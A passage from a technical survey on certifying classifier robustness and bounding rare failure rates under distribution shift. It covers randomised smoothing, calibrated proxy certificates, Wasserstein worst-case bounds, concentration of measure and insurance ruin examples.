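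Their Theorem 4.1 applies the DKW inequality to the clients' average losses to bound the share of clients whose loss reaches a threshold, for all thresholds at once. Their experiments used 500 clients with 1,000 inputs each. At 95% confidence, the formula adds about 10 percentage points to the observed share and lowers the threshold by 0.07 to allow for error in estimating each client's average loss. With 500,000 independent inputs, the DKW inequality would add less than 0.2 points.

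The n in the 3/n limit likewise becomes the number of clients. If the verifier certifies every input from 500 randomly chosen clients, the tester can conclude that at most 3/500, or 0.6%, of inputs are uncertified when each client counts equally. Using all 500,000 inputs as n would give a limit a thousand times lower, which the data don't support.

Najafi and colleagues also consider a later shift in the population of clients. The server queries each client for its worst-case loss at various radii, then looks for the worst combination of radii whose average stays close to the shift budget. The remaining terms account for sampling error and shrink to zero as the number of clients and the data per client grow. The Wasserstein theorem covers only the average loss. Experiments suggest that it extends to the whole distribution of losses across clients, but Najafi and colleagues leave the proof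 to future work.

### Certificates that may be wrong

Each certificate from randomised smoothing has some chance of being false, usually 0.001 according to Voráček. A tester with 10,000 such certificates can't be 95% sure that they are all true. Adding up the risks would guarantee that level of confidence only if each risk were at most 0.000005.

The bound on the failure rate holds even if some certificates are false. Suppose a share q of the population has a failing input within r, and the tester draws fresh noise for each input. Each such input has at least a 99.9% chance of remaining uncertified. If every sampled input is certified, the upper limit on q rises only from 3/n to 3/(0.999n).

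Reusing noise for every input weakens this argument, because one unlucky draw can produce many false certificates at once. Averaged over noise draws, their share of the population is still at most 0.1%, but by Markov's inequality the tester can be 95% sure only that the share is below 2%.

### Cheap certificates that hold on average

Randomised smoothing is also slow, because it typically runs the model thousands of times per input. This may be acceptable for a test sample but too slow for every input in deployment. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the certificate with a faster proxy that is allowed to be wrong at a limited rate. The proxy adds noise to the input once and approves the answer if the model's score for it is above a threshold.

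To set the threshold, they use a calibration sample of n inputs, which need no labels.

1. Run the full certificate on each calibration input at the chosen radius r.
2. Add noise once to each input and record the score.
3. Count the inputs that lack a full certificate but have a score above the threshold. Choose the lowest threshold for which this count plus one, divided by n + 1, is at most a target α_r.

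The added one allows for the possibility that the next input is a false approval. For normal noise with standard deviation σ, the target is

α_r = Φ( Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ ).

The target is stricter than the permitted rate α because an attacker who moves an input by r can make approval more likely. With α = 5%, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, the target is 1.6%. The method then needs at least 62 calibration inputs, because with fewer, the added one alone exceeds the target.

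Zargarbashi and colleagues prove that if someone alters each future input by at most r, the probability that the model's answer changes and the proxy still approves it is at most α. They assume that the calibration inputs and the unaltered future input are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and that the attacker can't see the noise. The guarantee is marginal, so it holds on average over calibration samples, future inputs and noise, not for each input or calibration sample. Errors in the smoothing certificates used for calibration can raise the limit from 5% to 5.1%.

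The method was tested on ImageNet with a 50-layer network, σ = 0.5 and α = 5%. The table shows the results at a radius of 0.14.

| Method | Share of images approved | Model runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing certificate | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.1% | 51 |
| Proxy, then full certificate if it rejects | 72.4% | 829 |

The proxy uses 50 of its 51 runs to determine the answer and one to check whether to approve it. Its measured rate of false approvals was 2.3%. The proxy performs worse at larger radii. At a radius of 0.5, it approved 29% of images on its own, compared with 55% for the full certificate.

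The calibration was repeated on CIFAR-10 with 500 random samples of each size. At a radius of 0.25, where the target is 1.6%, samples of 500 inputs gave an average rate of 1.58% with a standard deviation of 0.61 percentage points, so the rate exceeded the target in many samples. With 5,000 inputs, the standard deviation fell to 0.26 points. Testers who need 95% confidence in the particular threshold they deploy would have to add an allowance for this variation.

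The rate also differed between classes. Four of the ten classes exceeded the target at each of the two radii examined. Trucks had the highest rate, 2.6% at a radius of 0.25. At a radius of 0.12, about 12% of the approved cat and deer pictures lacked a full certificate.

A version that takes more computation runs the proxy on many noisy copies of each calibration input and can approve more images at larger radii. A threshold tuned on one set of noisy copies looks better on those copies than it is, so Zargarbashi and colleagues check the chosen threshold with fresh noise and approve nothing if it fails. They can reuse the calibration inputs for this check because their proof already allows for choosing the threshold after seeing those inputs.

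The argument behind the two-term bound also extends the fixed-radius guarantee to a Wasserstein shift. With a budget of ε in order-p Wasserstein distance, the probability that an answer changes and the proxy approves it is at most α + (ε/r)^p. For α = 5%, r = 0.25, p = 1 and ε = 0.005, this bound is 7%. To bound wrong answers instead of changed ones, the tester must add the model's error rate on unaltered inputs.

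## What the bound can say about very rare failures

The failure rates in the ten-input example are tens of per cent, but some systems need a rate nearer one in a million. Even with no shift, supporting that rate by sampling takes about three million inputs without a failure. A shift makes it much harder to support, because a budget that barely changes a rate of 10% can multiply a rate of one in a million by several thousand.

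### A normal input that fails above 3

Suppose an input is a single number with a standard normal distribution, and the system fails when the input is 3 or more. The nominal failure rate is 0.00135, and an input x below 3 is at distance 3 − x from failure. Let the budget be 0.01 standard deviations.

At order 1, the adversary moves every input between some point t and 3 up to 3. With φ for the normal density and Φ for its distribution function, this costs

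∫ₜ³ (3 − x)φ(x) dx = 3(Φ(3) − Φ(t)) − φ(t) + φ(3).

Setting the average distance moved to 0.01 gives t ≈ 2.10. The worst-case rate is the probability of an input above 2.10, which is 0.0179, or 13 times the nominal rate.

At order 2, the adversary pays the squared distance out of a total of 0.01² = 0.0001:

∫ₜ³ (3 − x)²φ(x) dx = 10(Φ(3) − Φ(t)) − (6 − t)φ(t) + 3φ(3).

The solution is t ≈ 2.68, and the rate is 0.0037. At order infinity, t is 2.99 and the rate is 0.0014.

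Now suppose the mean of the inputs rises by 0.01 and nothing else changes, which is a shift of size 0.01 at every order. The new failure rate is the probability of an input above 2.99, which is exactly the worst case at order infinity and only 3% higher than the nominal rate. With the same budget, the order-1 adversary leaves more than 98% of the inputs alone and moves the rest by 0.6 on average.

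The difference between the orders grows as failures become rarer. The next table gives failures per million inputs as the failure threshold moves outwards, with the budget fixed at 0.01.

| Failure threshold | Nominal | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,350 | 17,900 | 3,700 | 1,395 |
| 4 | 32 | 7,900 | 440 | 33 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 4,800 | 92 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.0010 | 3,400 | 31 | 0.0010 |

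The nominal rate falls by a factor of more than a million from the first row to the last, while the worst-case rate falls by a factor of about 120 at order 2 and only about 5 at order 1.

### A floor under the certifiable rate

Suppose every input lies within a distance D of failure, and the budget ε is at most D. The adversary can send the same fraction, (ε/D)^p, of every input's probability to the nearest failing point. No move is longer than D, so the average p-th power of the distance is at most (ε/D)^p × D^p = ε^p, which is within the budget. At least that fraction of the probability now fails. A budget larger than D lets the adversary make everything fail, so in general

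V_p(ε) ≥ min(1, (ε/D)^p).

Certifying a failure rate of one in a million therefore requires a budget of at most D/1,000,000 at order 1 and D/1,000 at order 2. The bound at order infinity has no such floor, because G(ε) can be zero.

Improving the system doesn't lower the floor unless it increases D, and D often has an upper limit. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, no two images are more than 1 apart when distance is the largest change in any value. If, for each label, at least one valid image makes the classifier fail, D is at most 1. At the budget of 8/255 that Le and colleagues used, no such classifier can have a worst-case failure rate below 3.1% at order 1 or 0.1% at order 2. Certifying a failure rate of one in a million at order 1 would require limiting the average change to 0.000001, about 1/3,900 of one brightness level. At order 2, the root mean square change could be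 up to a quarter of a level.

If the distances are unbounded, as in the normal example, the same argument works with (E[d(X)^p])^(1/p) in place of D. When the threshold is 3, the mean distance to failure is almost exactly 3, so the worst-case failure rate for a budget of 0.01 at order 1 is at least 0.01/3, or about 0.33%, and no integration is needed to find this bound.

### How slowly the worst case falls

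The threshold radius r* gives a closer estimate than D. The adversary uses its whole budget on inputs within r* of failure, and none of them moves farther than r*, so ε^p ≤ r*^p V_p(ε) and

V_p(ε) ≥ (ε/r*)^p.

For the threshold at 6, r* is about 2.0 at order 2. The lower bound is then 25 failures per million, and the exact rate is 31.

Ahn and colleagues use this inequality at order 2 for standard normal inputs and a convex failure region at distance R from the origin. As R grows with the budget ε fixed, the worst-case failure rate falls no faster than about ε²/R², while the nominal rate falls exponentially.

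One of their numerical examples uses a wedge-shaped failure region in the plane and a budget of 0.001. As the tip of the wedge moves from R = 2 to R = 5, the worst-case rate falls from 0.0024 to 0.0000031, a factor of about 780. The nominal rate, computed by integrating the normal density over the wedge, falls from 0.0013 to 0.0000000085, a factor of about 160,000.

Ordinary sampling estimates such rates poorly because hardly any samples land near the failure region. Ahn and colleagues instead draw samples just inside the edge of the enlarged region, in the direction of its nearest point, and weight each sample to correct for this choice. They use the same samples to find the threshold radius and the worst-case rate. For the wedge at R = 5, the estimate's variance was about 220,000 times smaller than with the same number of ordinary samples. They have proved the method's accuracy only for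 normal distributions and convex failure regions.

For heavy-tailed inputs, *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (Birghila, Aigner and Engelke, 2021) gives the exact rate at which the worst-case probability declines. The inputs are nonnegative numbers, such as insurance claims, and the nominal probability of exceeding x falls like a power of x. The distance between inputs y and z is |y^s − z^s|, where s is at least 1 and smaller than the exponent of the nominal tail. The worst-case probability of exceeding a large x is then approximately ε/x^s, regardless of the nominal exponent.

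The reason is the same as for the floor. Few inputs are already near a very large x, so the adversary has to move most of the probability there from much smaller values, at a transport cost of about x^s per unit.

With s = 1, a budget of 0.01 and claims that exceed x with probability 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, the nominal probability of a claim above 100 is one in a million, and the exact worst case is 140 in a million. For claims above 1,000, the nominal probability is one in a billion and the worst case is about 11 in a million. Raising the threshold tenfold therefore reduces the nominal probability by a factor of 1,000 but the worst case by a factor of only 13. Birghila and colleagues find that the worst-case tail depends more on the nominal tail under the φ-divergences than under the Wasserstein distance.

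Average losses in the tail grow even faster than probabilities. An adversary at order p can move the highest share m of inputs by the same distance, which raises the mean of that share by ε/m^(1/p). For a standard normal input and m of one in a million, the nominal mean is 4.95. An ε of 0.01 adds 10 to it at order 2 and 10,000 at order 1. Deo (2025), in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, proves that Wasserstein balls inflate a broad class of tail risk measures as m shrinks, and that the inflation is worse when the nominal tail is lighter.

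### An insurer's risk of ruin

A large worst-case failure rate can still be closer to the true rate than a tiny nominal one. Blanchet and Murthy show this with the example of an insurer that starts with some capital, collects premiums at a steady rate and pays claims that arrive at random times, on average one per unit of time. Premiums exceed expected claims by 10%. The insurer is ruined if its reserve reaches zero within 100 time units.

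An insurer with little data on claim sizes may approximate its reserve by Brownian motion, a continuous random path that depends only on the mean and variance of the claims. This makes the probability of ruin easy to compute, but it removes the jump that a very large claim causes. No KL ball around the Brownian model contains a model with such jumps.

In this problem an input is a whole path, and the worst-case probability of ruin equals the probability of ruin under the Brownian model for an insurer with less starting capital.

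Blanchet and Murthy use the Wasserstein distance of order 2 and estimate the budget from observed claims. They embed the claims process in a Brownian path, measure how far apart the two paths are, and choose a budget large enough for the ball to contain the claims process with high probability. The data come from a Pareto distribution, in which a claim exceeds x with probability 1/x^2.2. For comparison, they use an approximation to the true ruin probability that becomes accurate when the starting capital is large.

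| Starting capital | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced capital in the worst case | 28.2 | 50.8 | 62.8 | 69.4 | 74.3 |
| Worst-case probability of ruin | 22.9% | 4.9% | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.65% |
| Worst case divided by the approximation | 14.7 | 12.3 | 10.7 | 10.8 | 11.0 |
| Brownian estimate divided by the approximation | 3.3 | 0.11 | 0.00025 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻¹² |

With a starting capital of 200, the ruin probability is about one in 20 billion under the Brownian model, about one in 1,000 under the approximation, and one in 100 in the worst case. Measured against the approximation, the worst case is too high by a factor of 11 and the Brownian estimate is too low by a factor of almost 20 million.

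Blanchet and Murthy state that keeping the insurer's ruin probability to at most 1% takes capital of at least 60 in the Brownian model and about 200 in the worst case. Their table implies nearly 70 for the Brownian model, because the Brownian ruin probability with capital of 69.4 is 1.02%, the same as the worst-case probability with capital of 200. With either figure, the worst case roughly triples the required capital. They note that insurers facing uncertain models often multiply premiums or capital by 3 or 4, a rule of thumb known as the "hysteria factor". In their calculation, higher premiums alone can't replace the extra capital, because a few large claims can arrive before the insurer has collected enough.

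The factor stays at about 11 partly because of the choice of claims. At order 2, the worst-case probability falls roughly as the inverse square of the capital, and the true probability falls at nearly the same rate because the tail of the claims has an exponent of 2.2. With lighter-tailed claims, the true probability would fall faster than the worst case, and the bound would become looser as capital grew.

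In a second example, an insurer has two lines of business, with reserves x₁ and x₂. Regulators let it use only a fraction β of one line's positive reserve to cover the other, so ruin occurs when x₁ + βx₂ or βx₁ + x₂ falls to zero. In the worst case, the threshold in both conditions rises from zero to the same positive number. A method for simulating ordinary ruin can therefore simulate the worst case too.

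Blanchet and Murthy also suggest that this insurer set the budget using capital requirements it has agreed with its regulator in the past. For each requirement, the insurer computes the budget at which the worst-case ruin probability would have equaled the acceptable level. It then uses a suitable quantile of these budgets. The result reflects how cautious the insurer and regulator have been, which may differ from how wrong their models were.

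### What geometry implies about distances

The example of a normal input that fails above a threshold is more general than it looks. Suppose inputs have a standard normal distribution in any number of dimensions, distance is Euclidean, and the nominal failure rate is p₀. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that

G(r) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p₀) + r ).

The two sides are equal when the failure region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Among failure regions with the same probability, this one leaves the inputs outside it as far from failure as possible.

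When p₀ is one in a million, Φ⁻¹(p₀) is −4.75, so at least half of all inputs lie within 4.75 of failure. In 3,072 dimensions, two independent inputs are typically about 78 apart. A move of 4.75 spread evenly across the coordinates changes each one by less than a tenth of its standard deviation.

Because the worst-case rate can only rise when G rises, the inequality also limits how low any system can bring that rate on such inputs. At a nominal rate of one in a million and a budget of 0.01, the worst-case rate is at least 0.53% at order 1, 128 in a million at order 2, and 1.05 in a million at order infinity. A different architecture or training method can get below these figures only by lowering the nominal rate.

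Mathematicians call the general phenomenon concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, every region with a non-negligible share of the probability is close to almost all the rest. Points spread evenly over a sphere behave much like normally distributed inputs. On a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, half of the surface lies within about 0.09 of any region that covers a millionth of it.

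Results of this kind led some researchers to suggest that adversarial examples are unavoidable. Pydi and Jog (2019) list this among several competing explanations. Others are that networks behave too much like linear functions, and that they rely on features that predict the label well but are easy to disturb.

The inequality assumes that inputs follow a normal distribution or lie evenly on a sphere, and photographs do neither. Suppose inputs form two equally common clusters 100 units apart, and the system fails only in a tiny part of the first. Half of the inputs are then almost 100 units from failure, however many dimensions there are. Even for normal inputs, the inequality weakens when inputs vary more in some directions than in others, because r must be divided by the largest standard deviation in any direction. If that is 5 units, perhaps because overall brightness varies a lot, the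 upper bound on the distance to failure for half of the inputs grows from 4.75 to about 24 units.

A rough check against published attack results for CIFAR-10 suggests that photographs are less concentrated than images with independent pixels would be. If each pixel value varied independently within each class, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.25, a classifier that failed on 1% of each class would have at least 37% of images within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 from failure. On leading robust networks, AutoAttack found failures within that distance for only 24% of images on average, including those the networks already got wrong. The attack may have missed some failures, so this isn't proof.

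Pydi and Jog instead computed the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier could achieve on CIFAR-10, MNIST and two other image datasets. The values were above zero, so no classifier could be perfectly accurate under attack, even on the training images. This limit comes from images of different classes lying close together. It doesn't show whether most images are close to a rare failure.

### Too pessimistic, or a fair warning

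Deo considers the inflated tail risk a fault of the Wasserstein ball, which contains distributions with much heavier tails than P. In the normal example, raising the mean by 0.01 adds 45 failures per million inputs, while the order-1 worst case adds about 16,500. A regulator who based capital requirements or safety margins on the second figure might be guarding against a shift that will never happen.

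The ruin example supports the opposite view, that a very low nominal rate is fragile. The figure of one in 20 billion came from the shape of the Brownian model, and no record of claims could have confirmed it. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* takes a similar position on rare equipment failures, requiring the set of distributions to contain the true one with high confidence, or at least to include distributions that give unseen failures some probability.

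The disagreement is about whether a tester can rule out rare but large changes. A fault that moves a share m of the inputs by a distance D has size D × m^(1/p) at order p. The floor therefore means that a tester can certify a failure rate below m only if the budget is too small to include a fault that moves a share m of the inputs all the way to failure. If a corrupted file or a dropped sensor reading could affect one input in a million, and the system might fail on all of those inputs, the tester cannot promise a failure rate as low as one in a million under any measure of distance. Where physics or engineering prevents such changes, the order-1 bound is too pessimistic.

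A smaller budget lowers the bound, but it may have to be extremely small. For normally distributed inputs and a nominal failure rate of one in a million, the largest budgets that keep the worst case below two in a million are about 0.00000008 at order 1, 0.00009 at order 2 and 0.14 at order infinity. Comparing samples can't show that a shift is within the first two budgets, because the sampling error in a Wasserstein distance is far larger. The tester would need to know what causes the shift and how strong it can be.

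A higher order helps less than it seems to. At order 6, the floor allows a budget of up to D/10 for a failure rate of one in a million. A fault that moves one input in a million by D has an order-6 size of exactly D/10, so the tester must still exclude that fault to justify a smaller budget.

Counting gross faults separately from ordinary drift is often easier, as with the rotated pictures earlier. If all but a share q of the inputs move by at most r, the failure rate is at most G(r) + q. For a normally distributed input with a nominal failure rate of one in a million, the bound is 1.15 failures per million when r = 0.01 and q is one in ten million. The engineer then needs evidence for two separate claims, one about the size of ordinary changes and one about the frequency of gross faults.

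One can also restrict how the adversary moves probability. In *Model Risk Measurement under Wasserstein Distance*, Feng and Schlögl (2019) note that the worst-case plan sends all the probability from a given state to the single most harmful target, as if one opponent controlled the whole market. Real markets contain many participants who act more or less independently. Feng and Schlögl therefore require the transport plan to have enough entropy that probability from one state spreads over many others. This seems reasonable for drift that nobody directs, but it would be unsafe against a real attacker, who can choose one target.

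For tail risks, Deo replaces the Wasserstein ball with a divergence ball that excludes any distribution with a heavier tail than the ball's centre. The centre is a model whose tail Deo extrapolates from less extreme levels, where there are enough data to estimate it. If the true tail satisfies the usual conditions of extreme value theory, the worst-case risk grows at the same rate as the true risk. In experiments that included Danish fire insurance losses and share returns, this method gave much lower worst-case risks than Wasserstein balls without understating the true risk. The method's protection depends on estimating the tail correctly. A ball of this kind around the insurer's Brownian model would have excluded the heavy-tailed claims that made the Brownian estimate so wrong.
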